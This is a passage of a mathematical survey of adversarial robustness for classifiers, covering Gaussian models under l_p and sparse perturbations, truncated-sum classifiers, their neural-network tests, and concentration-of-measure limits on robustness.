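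Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the norm that describes the scatter of the data. If the adversary's ball has the same shape as the scatter, the same classifier is best at every radius. Otherwise, some coordinates improve accuracy on unaltered inputs but reduce it under attack. This explanation applies when the classes are equally likely. In Dobriban and colleagues' example, the norms match and the trade-off comes from unequal class sizes.

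### The radius at which robustness disappears

No classifier does better than random guessing once the ball contains μ, which happens when its radius reaches ‖μ‖_p. The effect of p on this radius is clearest when the signal is spread evenly across coordinates.

Let μ = (1, …, 1)/√d, with Σ the identity. Its Euclidean length is 1 for every d, so the ordinary error is always Φ̄(1), or about 16 percent. Both μ and the ball stay the same if we reorder the coordinates, so z* must have equal coordinates too. The largest equal change in an l_p ball is ε·d^(−1/p) per coordinate. Each coordinate of μ therefore shrinks from d^(−1/2) to d^(−1/2) − ε·d^(−1/p), and the optimal robust error is

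Φ̄(1 − ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p)),

up to the radius d^(1/p − 1/2), where it reaches ½. Halfway to that radius it is Φ̄(0.5), or about 31 percent. If all the signal sits in one coordinate instead, so that μ = (1, 0, …, 0), the optimal robust error is Φ̄(1 − ε) for every p ≥ 1, and the limit is always 1. For d = 10,000 the radii at which robustness disappears are as follows.

| Ball | Signal spread over all coordinates | Signal in one coordinate |
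|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 100 | 1 |
| l_2 | 1 | 1 |
| l_4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| l_∞ | 0.01 | 1 |

For the spread-out data, the change that causes an error is the same in every row, a shift of 0.01 in each coordinate, but it is measured in a different norm. The data are therefore not 10,000 times as robust to l_1 changes as to l_∞ changes. Comparing values across a row is more informative because the ball is the same. Spreading the signal multiplies the tolerable l_1 radius by 100 and divides the tolerable l_∞ radius by 100.

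Two problems with the same ordinary error can have very different robust errors. Dan and colleagues compare two means of length 6, one spread evenly across the coordinates and one in a single coordinate, against an l_∞ adversary with radius 6/√d. The two problems are equally easy without an adversary, but under attack the optimal robust error is ½ for the spread-out mean and, in high dimensions, below 10^−8 for the single-coordinate mean.

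For p below 1, a linear rule has the same robust error as under the l_1 ball of the same radius, because the worst-case change in a linear function is the same over both balls. In the spread-out example with d = 10,000, every linear rule is therefore useless from radius 100 onwards. But the adversary can shift μ to zero only if the ball contains that shift, which at p = ½ requires a radius of a million. Between these radii, linear rules fail, but the shifting argument does not show that other classifiers must fail too.

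### One coordinate changed without limit

When inputs are unbounded, a sparse adversary that can change one coordinate by any amount can shift the score of any non-constant linear rule far enough to flip every answer, so the rule has robust error 1. A constant rule ignores the input and is right on one of the two equally likely classes, so its robust error is ½.

Delgosha and colleagues, who study sparse changes in this same Gaussian model, write that every linear rule has robust error ½ once k ≥ 1. Under their definition of robust error, which is the usual one, this is true only of constant rules, and every other linear rule has a higher error. A non-constant rule would have error ½ against a weaker adversary that had to push the sum in the same direction for both classes. Their conclusion that linear rules are useless here holds either way.

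The failure depends on extreme values. In the spread-out example with d = 10,000 and equal weights, an adversary who alters one coordinate must change it by about 100 to flip the classification of a typical + input, while that coordinate normally varies by about 1. A linear rule includes that extreme value in its sum, whereas a rule that first dropped the most extreme terms would ignore it.

### Inputs with a limited range

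If every coordinate must stay in [0,1], the limit for a capped sparse set with ε = 1 applies, so an adversary who can change up to k coordinates can change w·x + b by at most the sum of the k largest |w_i|. A linear classifier therefore stays correct on any correctly classified input for which |w·x + b| is greater than this sum.

Spreading a linear classifier's weights over many coordinates helps against sparse perturbations. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0.55 in the + class and 0.45 in the − class, and standard deviation 0.2. A rule that compares one coordinate with 0.5 fails on every input, because the adversary can set that coordinate to 0 or 1. If the rule instead compares the average of all the coordinates with 0.5, changing 20 coordinates moves the average by at most 0.02, which leaves a typical input 0.03 from the boundary. The average has a standard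 deviation of about 0.0063, so the robust error against 20 changes is roughly one in a million. The adversary needs to change about 50 coordinates, or 5 percent of them, to flip a typical input.

Spreading the weights also helps on unbounded inputs if each change is capped. In the earlier 101-coordinate example, suppose the adversary may change one coordinate by up to 2. The worst-case change in the linear score is then the same as in the l_1 ball of radius 2, so the last column of that table applies. The rule that uses only the first coordinate has 50 percent error, and the equal-weight rule has 2.3 percent. No linear rule can do better than 2.3 percent, though the optimality theorem no longer rules out a better nonlinear rule. Against an l_∞ adversary, concentrating the weights is better, because the worst-case change depends on the sum of all the absolute weights.

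Researchers were spreading weights for this reason before adversarial images drew wide attention. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered dead camera pixels and spam that omits telltale words. In their model, an adversary sets up to K features of each input to zero. Against a linear rule, the most damaging choice is the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Letting the adversary partially delete features does not change the worst case, so Globerson and Roweis could train the rule by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that can be solved efficiently.

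Globerson and Roweis tested their rule on artificial data with 20 features, one of which was much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test inputs, the error of a support vector machine, a standard linear method, rose, while the error of their own rule, trained for K = 1, stayed roughly constant. They also trained rules on handwritten digits and looked at which 50 pixels the adversary would delete. In one image of a five, the deletions made the digit look as much as possible like a three.

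Deleting a feature is a milder change than replacing it, because the new value must be zero. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, studied both deletion and a form of corruption. Their examples include a patient who has missed some medical tests and a fingerprint scanner with a greasy smudge. They cap the largest absolute weight, which pushes the learner towards rules that use many features. With the more usual penalty on the Euclidean length of w, a learner is likely to put most of its weight on one feature if that feature happens to equal the label, and deleting that feature alone then ruins the rule.

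In Dekel and Shamir's corruption model, the adversary picks which features to corrupt, but their new values come from random noise with mean zero. Some of the errors cancel out, so if the weights are bounded by a constant, the safety margin Dekel and Shamir require grows only as √N, where N is the number of corrupted features. An adversary who also chooses the values can make all N errors shift the classifier's score in the same direction, so the damage can grow in proportion to N.

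## The best classifier when a few coordinates can be changed arbitrarily

Linear rules fail once an adversary can change one coordinate without limit, so Delgosha and colleagues designed a classifier that leaves the most extreme terms out of the weighted sum. They proved that no other classifier tolerates a much larger budget when the coordinates are independent and d is very large.

Delgosha and colleagues use the two-class normal model of the previous section. Let Σ be diagonal, with standard deviation σ_i in coordinate i, and call ν_i = μ_i/σ_i the strength of that coordinate. They scale the problem so that ν has Euclidean length 1. The lowest possible error rate without an adversary is then Φ̄(1), or about 16 percent.

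### Filter, truncate, take the sign

Their classifier, FilTrun, works in four steps.

1. Keep a chosen set F of coordinates and ignore the rest.
2. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its usual weight, μ_i/σ_i².
3. Drop the k largest and the k smallest products, and add up the others.
4. Output the sign of the total.

The designer chooses F from μ, σ and k, without looking at the input. Dropping the extreme products is called truncation, a technique from robust statistics that protects averages against corrupted data.

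Suppose the products are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1, which sum to 8. With k = 1, truncation drops the 3 and the −1, leaving a total of 6. If the adversary changes the 3 to −1,000, the ordinary sum falls to −995. Truncation drops the −1,000 and one of the 2s, leaving 3, so the truncated classifier still outputs +.

### How far k changes can move the total

Delgosha and colleagues' first lemma bounds the adversary's influence. If x and x′ differ in at most k coordinates, and k is below d/2, then the truncated total for x′ differs from the ordinary sum w·x by at most

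8k · max |w_i x_i|.

The maximum is over the products before the attack, so it does not matter how extreme the adversary's values are.

To prove this, let M be the largest |w_i x_i|. After the attack, any product larger than M in absolute value must come from an altered coordinate. There are at most k of these, so truncation removes them all and leaves only products of absolute value at most M. The truncated sums before and after the attack can differ because of three groups of products: at most 2k that remain only before it, at most 2k that remain only after it, and at most k altered products that remain both times. Each group contributes at most 2kM, since a product in the third group can change by up to 2M, so the two sums differ by at most 6kM. Truncating the original products removes 2k terms of absolute value at most M, which changes their sum by at most 2kM. The truncated sum after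 the attack is therefore within 8kM of the full original sum.

A direct count gives the exact worst case. Altering k products shifts the sorted list by at most k places, so the products that survive truncation add up to at least as much as the d − 2k smallest original ones. The adversary can reach this minimum by making the k largest products very negative, because truncation then drops those k along with the next k largest. The adversary can therefore reduce the total by at most the sum of the 2k largest original products. In the example, this reduced the total from 8 to 3. The sum is at most 2kM, so the constant 8 in the lemma can be replaced by 2.

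Delgosha and colleagues use the lemma to bound FilTrun's robust error. With normal data, the products rarely exceed 2√(2 log d) times the largest |ν_i| in F, where log is the natural logarithm. Writing ν_F for the strengths of the coordinates in F, they find that the robust error is at most

1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄( ‖ν_F‖_2 − 16k √(2 log d) · ‖ν_F‖_∞ / ‖ν_F‖_2 ).

The first term accounts for the rare inputs with larger products. In the second term, the adversary's influence grows with the strongest coordinate in F, which is the reason for filtering.

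### An adversary who keeps or erases each value

To show that no classifier can do much better, Delgosha and colleagues describe an adversary who removes all information about the label from a set A of coordinates.

Take one coordinate with σ_i = 1 and μ_i > 0, and an input with label +. If x_i is negative, it already points towards the wrong label, and the adversary keeps it. If x_i is positive, the adversary keeps it with probability

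p_i = exp(−2μ_i x_i),

which is the density of x_i under label − divided by its density under label +. Otherwise the adversary erases x_i by replacing it with a random number between −1 and 1. For inputs with label −, the signs are reversed.

Under both labels, the density of the kept values is then the lower of the two bell curves at each point. The erased values also look the same under both labels, so the coordinate carries no information about y. The adversary rarely needs to erase weak coordinates. With μ_i = 0.01, it erases a value of 1 about 2 percent of the time and a value of 3 about 6 percent of the time.

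The formula for the altered value in Delgosha and colleagues' paper swaps keeping and erasing. The two densities match only if the adversary keeps the value with probability p_i. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) corrects this when it restates the strategy, but still gives a keeping probability of 0, instead of 1, for values that point towards the wrong label. Neither error affects the theorem.

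The adversary erases coordinate i with probability 1 − 2Φ̄(|ν_i|), which is at most about 0.8|ν_i|. The average number of erasures is therefore at most 0.8 times the sum of |ν_i| over A. If an input would require more erasures than log d times that sum, the adversary leaves it unchanged. This happens with probability at most 1/log d. A classifier facing this adversary can use only the coordinates outside A, so its error is at least Φ̄ of their combined strength, minus 1/log d.

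### Which coordinates the adversary erases first

Erasing a weak coordinate takes about 0.8|ν_i| changes on average and removes ν_i² from the squared signal. The adversary therefore removes more signal per change by erasing stronger coordinates, and should erase those first. The designer can prepare for this attack by making the classifier ignore the same coordinates.

Let S_c be the sum of |ν_i| over the strongest coordinates, taken in decreasing order of strength until their combined Euclidean strength reaches c. For large d, the optimal robust error is at most about Φ̄(√(1 − c²)) at a budget of S_c/log d, and at least about the same value at a budget of S_c·log d. FilTrun achieves the upper bound by discarding the strongest coordinates, so it is optimal up to logarithmic factors in the budget.

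When the signal is spread evenly, so that every ν_i is 1/√d, S_c equals c²√d, and FilTrun needs no filtering. If k grows more slowly than √(d/log d), FilTrun's robust error tends to 16 percent, the same as without an adversary. If k is √d·log d, every classifier's robust error is at least ½ in the limit.

To show why filtering matters, Delgosha and colleagues make one coordinate stronger, with μ_1 = d^(−1/3), and keep the rest near d^(−1/2). Their bound covers budgets only up to about d^(1/3) if F includes the strong coordinate, but up to nearly √d if F excludes it. At d = 10,000, excluding it raises the ordinary error by less than 0.03 percentage points.

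But calculating the worst case exactly shows that the classifier does not need to discard this coordinate. The bound counts each of the adversary's 2k largest products as if it were as large as the strongest, but only one comes from the strong coordinate. Keeping that coordinate lets the adversary reduce the total by only about d^(−1/3) more, which vanishes as d grows. The truncated rule therefore withstands budgets up to nearly √d whether or not it uses the coordinate, so discarding it improves only the bound.

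Filtering does matter when there are strong coordinates at every scale. In another of their examples, the coordinates form n blocks of sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, and each block carries an equal share of the squared signal. Erasing a block of size b takes about √(b/n) changes, so a budget of d^α is enough for the blocks with up to about d^(2α) coordinates, a fraction 2α of all blocks. For α up to ½, the optimal robust error therefore tends to

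Φ̄(√(1 − 2α)).

The error rises gradually from 16 percent at α = 0 to 24 percent at α = ¼ and 50 percent at α = ½. (Delgosha and colleagues print Φ̄(1 − 2α), which doesn't follow from their definitions.) Without filtering, the 2k largest products would overwhelm the signal at any α above 0. FilTrun must discard the blocks that the adversary could erase, and its error on unaltered inputs rises by the same amount. In this example robustness reduces accuracy, whereas with an evenly spread signal the loss vanishes in the limit.

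When the coordinates are correlated, Delgosha and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds but leave open whether the two match. To prove the lower bound, they rescale every coordinate to have variance 1. They can do this because rescaling a coordinate, say from metres to centimetres, does not affect how many coordinates the adversary has altered. The same step would fail for an l_p-bounded adversary, since rescaling changes the size of δ.

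### Ten thousand weak coordinates

These results describe the limit of very large d. An example of realistic size is d = 10,000, with every μ_i = 0.01 and every σ_i = 1.

A simple robust rule is to take a majority vote of the signs of the coordinates. Each coordinate has the correct sign with probability 0.504, so on average the correct signs outnumber the wrong ones by about 80, with a standard deviation of 100. Each change can flip one sign and so reduce the lead by 2. The robust error is therefore

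Φ̄(0.798 − 0.02k).

Another option is to clip every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1 and add up the results. A single change can then move the sum by at most 2, and the robust error is about Φ̄(0.950 − 0.028k). The robust error of the truncated sum follows from the exact worst case, in which the adversary removes the 2k largest products. The table gives the calculated robust errors.

| Rule | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 40 |
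|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truncated sum | 16% | 18% | 36% | 89% |
| Clipped sum | 17% | 18% | 25% | 56% |
| Majority vote | 21% | 22% | 27% | 50% |

The truncated sum reaches 50 percent at about 17 changes, well before the majority vote does. It is optimal only in the limit. With 10,000 coordinates and ten or more changes, dropping more than k products at each end works better. The majority vote is the extreme case, because if d is odd and truncation leaves only the middle product, that product has the majority sign.

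The published upper bound is too loose to show any of this. At k = 1 it is 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.61, which is worse than guessing, while the true robust error is 0.18. The first term, 1/√(2 log d), falls below 0.01 only when d has more than 2,000 digits. That term comes from a loose step in the proof, and a tighter estimate of how often large products occur would make it negligible. The general matching bound is even looser, and is no better than guessing until d exceeds 10^222.

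The erasing adversary also does better than the theorem guarantees. On average it changes about 80 of the 10,000 coordinates, and 110 changes are enough for all but about one input in a thousand. So at k = 110, no classifier can do noticeably better than guessing. The theorem requires a budget of 921, and even then guarantees only that the error is at least 39 percent.

### How sharp the threshold is

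In the evenly spread case, Delgosha and colleagues describe a phase transition at k = √d, below which the adversary has no effect and above which no classifier beats random guessing. This is correct when k grows as a power of d, k = d^α, because the optimal robust error then tends to 16 percent for every α below ½ and to 50 percent for every α above ½.

But the jump depends on the choice of scale. For this signal, the optimal robust error against an l_p ball with p ≥ 1 varies smoothly with the radius, though it also jumps if we write the radius as a power of d.

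On a finer scale, the error against sparse changes is also gradual. Let k = t√d for a fixed t. The majority vote's robust error is then close to Φ̄(0.798 − 2t), which rises smoothly and reaches ½ at about t = 0.4. At t = 0.2, the erasing adversary can erase a quarter of the coordinates, which raises the error of every classifier to at least Φ̄(√¾), or about 19 percent. The majority vote's error is 35 percent, so the optimal error at this budget lies between 19 and 35 percent, strictly between the two values on either side of the jump.

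The difference between the scales matters at practical sizes. With 10,000 coordinates, 40 changes correspond to α = 0.4, which is below the theorem's threshold, but the majority vote is already no better than guessing.

### Values of p between 0 and 1

Delgosha and colleagues treat only sparse changes. The calculation below extends the evenly spread example to adversaries whose changes δ satisfy Σ|δ_i|^p ≤ s, with p between 0 and 1. This constraint describes an l_p ball of radius ε, where s = ε^p.

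Clipping also works here. A change of δ_i moves a coordinate clipped to [−1, 1] by at most min(|δ_i|, 2), which is at most 2^(1−p)|δ_i|^p. The clipped sum therefore moves by less than 2s. Its mean and standard deviation are both about 0.7√d, so an adversary with s well below √d has almost no effect.

For the opposite bound, the adversary uses the same probabilities as before but replaces each erased value with 0. Erasing x_i adds |x_i|^p to the total perturbation, which averages between 0.8√d and √d, depending on p. An adversary with s slightly above that average can erase all the information, so every classifier fails when s is a constant times √d.

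Linear rules fail at a much smaller radius, √d, the same as for the l_1 ball. This radius corresponds to s = d^(p/2). The table gives the order of magnitude of these thresholds.

| Adversary's limit | Linear rules fail | Every classifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| k altered coordinates | 1 | √d |
| Σ\|δ_i\|^p, with 0 < p < 1 | d^(p/2) | √d |
| Σ\|δ_i\| | √d | √d |

As p rises from 0 to 1, linear classifiers improve until they match the best classifier to within a constant factor. The threshold for all classifiers stays near √d throughout.

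With d = 10,000 and p = ½, linear rules fail at s = 10, a radius of 100. At that radius, the clipped sum still has a robust error of at most 23 percent, and it beats guessing up to a radius of at least 2,300. Erasing defeats every classifier once the radius reaches about 13,500, compared with a million for the earlier shifting argument.

The majority vote, however, is worse than a linear rule at p = ½. The adversary can flip the 40 positive coordinates closest to zero, which are typically all at most 0.01. These flips add only about 2.7 to the sum, but would count as 40 changes under a sparse budget. A rule suited to sparse changes may therefore be fragile if small changes use less of the adversary's budget than large ones, even when p is well below 1.

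### Noise that is not normal

The √d threshold does not depend on the noise being normal. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani) considers inputs x_i = yc/√d + z_i, where c is a constant and the z_i are independent noise with a known density q. Its classifier computes the log-likelihood ratio of y = +1 to y = −1 for each coordinate, drops the k largest and k smallest of these values, and takes the sign of the sum of the rest.

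For any fixed a > 0, if the budget is below d^(1/2−a), the robust error tends to Φ̄(c√I), the best error possible without an adversary. Here I is the Fisher information of the noise, which measures how easy it is to detect a small shift in the noise. For normal noise, I is 1 divided by the variance. If the budget is above d^(1/2+a), the robust error of every classifier tends to at least ½.

The density must be positive everywhere and three times continuously differentiable, and its logarithm must not change too abruptly. Delgosha and colleagues verify these conditions for densities, including the normal, of the form e raised to a polynomial whose highest power is even and has a negative coefficient. Laplace noise does not meet the smoothness condition because its density has a sharp peak at zero.

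The adversary pairs each + input with a − input so that the two agree in as many coordinates as possible, then sets the coordinates where they differ to zero. For normal noise, d = 10,000 and c = 1, this changes about 80 coordinates on average, the same number as erasing.

An adversary can use half as many changes per input by altering both inputs until they are identical. Of the coordinates where they disagree, it changes half in the + input to match the − input, and the other half in the − input to match the + input. By this calculation, about 40 changes per input are enough on average, and 55 are nearly always enough. Since the majority vote beats guessing up to 39 changes, the budget at which no classifier beats guessing lies between 39 and roughly 55.

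### Truncation in neural networks

Choosing the best set F requires searching over subsets of coordinates, which can be intractable in practice. Beliaev and colleagues proved that this search is unnecessary if the designer instead chooses the weights that minimize the robust error of the truncated rule. In the limit, the budgets this rule tolerates scale with the same power of d as those the best possible classifier tolerates. Giving a coordinate zero weight has much the same effect as discarding it, so optimizing the weights can replace the separate filtering step.

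The proof assumes that the best weights are known. For neural networks, Beliaev and colleagues use adversarial training to choose the weights instead. In tests on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they truncated every weighted sum in the network's first layer, with k = 10. On CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, they truncated the input to VGG-19, a standard convolutional network.

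They trained each network, with and without truncation, on examples from Sparse-RS, an attack that searches randomly for pixels to change and uses only the network's output scores. Pixel values could span 100 times their normal range, which effectively removed the cap. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when the attack could make up to 5,000 queries per image.

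| Network | Unaltered | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7 | 39.7 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3 | 67.8 | 53.1 |

Truncation raised the measured robustness considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But these figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy, and the attack seems to have missed many errors. For the truncated MNIST network with 8 altered pixels, accuracy fell from 85.9 percent at 300 queries to 73.2 at 1,000 and 58.8 at 5,000, so a longer search might well have lowered it further.

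In the later journal version, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2024), Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues compared attacks limited to pixel values between 0 and 1 with attacks that could use values from −50 to 50. Two of their truncated networks had higher measured accuracy against the wider range. True robust accuracy cannot rise when the adversary has more options, so the wider-range attack must have missed changes that would have caused errors. Beliaev and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space and advise against comparing the two sets of results.

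They did not design an attack against truncation. They doubt that one would change the results, since Sparse-RS already caused many errors, but they accept that an attacker who knew the truncation weights could choose changes small enough to avoid being dropped. The exact worst case for a truncated sum gives some reason for concern, because the adversary can remove the 2k largest products from a neuron's sum. In a network with 784 inputs, many of them zero, these products may carry much of the signal.

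Truncation also helps less when pixel values have a narrow range. Beliaev and colleagues point out that many MNIST pixels are already black or white, so an altered pixel does not stand out. They expect truncation to work better on text, where a replaced word has no natural limit on its size, but they did not test this.

### Piecewise linear networks

Most neural networks use the ReLU function, which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies a linear formula in each. Delgosha and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Adi Shamir and colleagues for the claim that every piecewise linear classifier fails completely against sparse changes, and Beliaev and colleagues repeat the claim with the same citation. Elsewhere, Delgosha and colleagues describe the 2019 paper more modestly, as a framework for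 showing that arbitrarily deep networks have adversarial examples with few altered coordinates.

The broad claim is false, because FilTrun is piecewise linear. For a given order of the products, the truncated total is an ordinary sum, and the formula changes only when the order does. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, because the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), and a network that can compare pairs of numbers this way can sort a list. The earlier majority-of-three rule, which outputs the sign of the median, is also piecewise linear, yet changing one coordinate cannot flip its output when all three signs are correct.

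As one coordinate moves far in either direction and the others stay fixed, the output of a piecewise linear network eventually follows a straight line. If that line slopes towards the wrong label, a large enough change to this coordinate alone flips the answer. In a truncated sum the line is flat, because truncation drops the extreme product and the total no longer depends on it. Ordinary training on images does nothing to make these lines flat far outside the normal range of pixel values. That would explain why the untruncated MNIST network failed on every image, even after adversarial training, once the attack could use such values.

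## Data distributions on which no classifier is robust

The limits in the last two sections hold for normally distributed classes. A more general argument applies to many other distributions. The idea comes from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a study of data on two concentric spheres, and it has three steps.

1. The classifier errs on a set of inputs whose probability is not negligible, say 1 percent.
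2. The distribution is concentrated, which means that almost every input lies near any set of that probability.
3. Almost every input therefore lies near an error, and an adversary who can move it that far can cause a mistake.

The argument does not depend on the type of classifier, how it was trained or the shape of its error set. It does rely on defining an error as a mismatch with the true label of the altered input, not that of the original. If the argument holds, the question of why a model is vulnerable reduces to why it makes any errors at all, as *Adversarial Spheres* points out.

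### Talagrand's inequality for changed coordinates

Talagrand's inequality makes the second step precise for sparse changes. Suppose the coordinates vary independently, each with any distribution whatever. For a set E of probability P(E), the probability that a random input lies within k changed coordinates of E is at least

1 − e^(−k²/d) / P(E).

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on functions of independent variables. Let f(x) be the number of coordinates an adversary must change to move x into E. Changing one coordinate changes f by at most 1, so the probability that f is at least t below its mean a is at most e^(−2t²/d), and the same bound holds for f being at least t above a. Since f is zero on E, P(E) is at most e^(−2a²/d). For k above a, the probability that f is at least k is at most e^(−2(k−a)²/d). The product of these two bounds is at most e^(−k²/d), because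 a² + (k − a)² is at least k²/2.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The table then gives how many changes are enough to reach E from 95 percent of inputs.

| Error without an adversary | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 78 | 153 | 1,070 |
| One in a million | 115 | 228 | 1,591 |

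These dimensions are those of a 28 by 28 greyscale image and of colour images with 32 and 224 pixels on each side. At an error of 1 percent, the required share of the coordinates falls from 10 percent to 5 and then to 0.7 percent. The budget grows as √d, as it does for the Gaussian classes of the last section. Cutting the classifier's error by a factor of ten thousand raises the budget by only about half. The error would have to shrink exponentially as d grows to force the adversary to change a fixed share of the coordinates.

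The bound is close to the best possible. If the inputs are 784 random bits and the classifier errs on the 1 percent of strings with the most ones, an adversary must be allowed to change up to 56 bits to reach an error from 95 percent of strings.

For small budgets, however, the inequality gives no information. With 20 changes and d = 784, e^(−k²/d) is 0.60, so the bound is negative for any classifier whose ordinary error is below 60 percent. With 78 changes, an adversary can repaint a block of 7 by 11 pixels in a handwritten digit, which might turn it into another digit.

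*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an adversary can still find such errors in polynomial time even when the classifier's error shrinks with d, provided it shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in d.

### Other concentrated distributions

For a general distribution and distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues use the concentration function α(b), the largest possible probability that an input lies farther than b from a set of probability at least ½. They prove that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of a misclassified input.

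To see why, suppose the set S of inputs farther than b from every error has probability at least ½. Then at most α(b) of the distribution lies farther than b from S. The error set has probability greater than α(b), so some error lies within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S. The same property then extends the result from half of the inputs to nearly all of them. If α(b′) is at most 5 percent, a budget of b + b′ reaches an error from at least 95 percent of inputs.

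Applying the concentration function twice costs some precision. For 784 independent coordinates and an error of 1 percent, this route gives 119 changes instead of 78. In exchange, the theorem covers every distribution with a known concentration function. For many of them, known as normal Lévy families, α(b) is at most a constant times e^(−cb²d) once distances are scaled so that typical inputs are about 1 apart. Examples are

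- uniform points on a sphere, in a ball or in a cube, under Euclidean distance;
- normally distributed points, under Euclidean distance;
- rotations in high dimensions; and
- random orderings of a list, where the distance is the number of positions that differ.

In each case, an adversary needs to move a typical input by only about 1/√d of the typical distance between inputs. For sparse changes, that typical distance is proportional to d, so the adversary again needs to change only about √d coordinates.

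### The sphere and the cube, norm by norm

The argument so far does not apply to a classifier with no errors on unaltered inputs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) covers this case by replacing the error set with the region where the classifier outputs any label other than a given class c. If the classifier assigns at most half of the space to c, this region fills at least half of the space, and by concentration of measure almost every point is close to it. At most one class can fail this condition.

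The result also depends on how tightly the class is packed. Let U be the highest density of class c, relative to a uniform spread over the whole space. A class that is spread evenly over a tenth of the space has U = 10. On a sphere of radius 1, a random input from the class is misclassified or lies within distance ε of a different label with probability at least

1 − U √(π/8) e^(−(d−1)ε²/2),

where distance runs along the surface. For U = 10 and d = 3,072, this reaches 95 percent at ε = 0.056, an angle of about three degrees.

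On the cube [0,1]^d, the corresponding probability is at least

1 − U Φ̄( √(2π) ε ) for p ≥ 2, and 1 − U Φ̄( √(2π/d) ε ) for p = 1.

(Shafahi and colleagues also print a simpler version with 2π in an exponent where their own lemma gives π. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use the correct value.)

For sparse changes, Shafahi and colleagues use the same kind of bound as Talagrand's and get a guarantee of 1 − 2U e^(−k²/d). Their lemma extends to small p, with Σ|δ_i|^p in place of k. The table gives the calculated size of change at which each guarantee reaches 95 percent, again for U = 10 and d = 3,072.

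| Perturbation | Size that guarantees 95 percent | Largest change possible in the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 136 coordinates | 3,072 coordinates |
| l_p with p = ½ | 18,400 | 9.4 million |
| l_1 | 57 | 3,072 |
| l_2 | 1.03 | 55 |
| l_∞ | 1.03 | 1 |

The l_1 and l_2 guarantees start at about 2 percent of the largest possible change, but the l_∞ guarantee starts only at a change larger than the full range of every coordinate. If the classifier assigns only a tenth of the cube to the class, a sharper form of the bound lowers the required size from 1.03 to 0.52 for both l_2 and l_∞. The l_∞ result is still uninformative, because changing each coordinate by at most 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

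Shafahi and colleagues say that the l_∞ bound is nearly tight, so a better proof could not improve it much. To see why, suppose that inputs are spread evenly over the cube and the label is + when x_1 is above 0.5 and − otherwise. A classifier that applies this rule labels every unaltered input correctly, and an l_∞ adversary with radius 8/255 can change its answer on only 6.3 percent of them. Expanding half of the cube by a small ε in l_∞ distance adds a volume of ε, which matches the bound. Robustness to small l_∞ changes is therefore possible even for data spread over the whole cube. But a sparse adversary can flip every answer by changing one coordinate, and so can an l_2 adversary with radius just above 0.5, which is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal of 55.

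Shafahi and colleagues remark that the l_∞ guarantee is much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Much of this difference arises because coordinates are smaller on the sphere. A random point there typically has coordinates of size about 1/√d, or 0.018 here, so a change of 0.056 is three times that size. On the cube, a change of 1.03 is between three and four times a coordinate's standard deviation.

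### Data that fill almost none of the cube

All of these guarantees weaken as U grows, and for images U may be enormous, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and randomly set pixels almost never look like a photograph. If a class is spread evenly over a box that covers half the range of each of 784 coordinates, then U is 2^784, and the sparse guarantee gives no information when the adversary can change fewer than 654 coordinates.

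Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the effect by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They prove that the l_2 radius at which every classifier fails is then exactly b times as large, as is the l_2 norm of each image. The higher dimension doesn't make robust classification harder, because U grows just fast enough to offset it. The sparse case shows how much Talagrand's inequality relies on independence. Overwriting one original pixel now takes b² changes, so the number of changes a sparse attack needs grows in proportion to d, not √d.

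Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, turn the objection into a theorem. A distribution is localized if it puts most of its probability on a set of very small volume. Suppose a classifier on [0,1]^d has robust error at most η against k changed coordinates. Then at least one class puts a share of at least 1 − η of its probability on a set of volume at most

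C e^(−k²/d), where C = 1/(1 − V)

and V is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof applies Talagrand's inequality to volume rather than to the data distribution. Call a point safe for a class if the classifier assigns it to that class and changing up to k coordinates cannot alter the label. Let V be the volume of the region the classifier assigns to the class. Each safe point differs in more than k coordinates from every point in the rest of the cube, which has volume 1 − V, so the safe points fill at most e^(−k²/d)/(1 − V) of the cube. If the classifier has robust error η, then for at least one class, a fraction of at least 1 − η of its inputs are safe.

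For small budgets this condition is very weak. At k = 20 and d = 784, the factor is again 0.60, and if the classifier assigns at least 40 percent of the cube to the class, the theorem requires nothing. At k = 100 the factor is about 3 in a million, but the condition is still fairly easy to meet because volume shrinks quickly in high dimensions. A box has this volume if each of its 784 sides has length 0.984, so a class meets the condition if its images leave just 1.6 percent of each pixel's range unused. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor at k = 100 is still 0.94.

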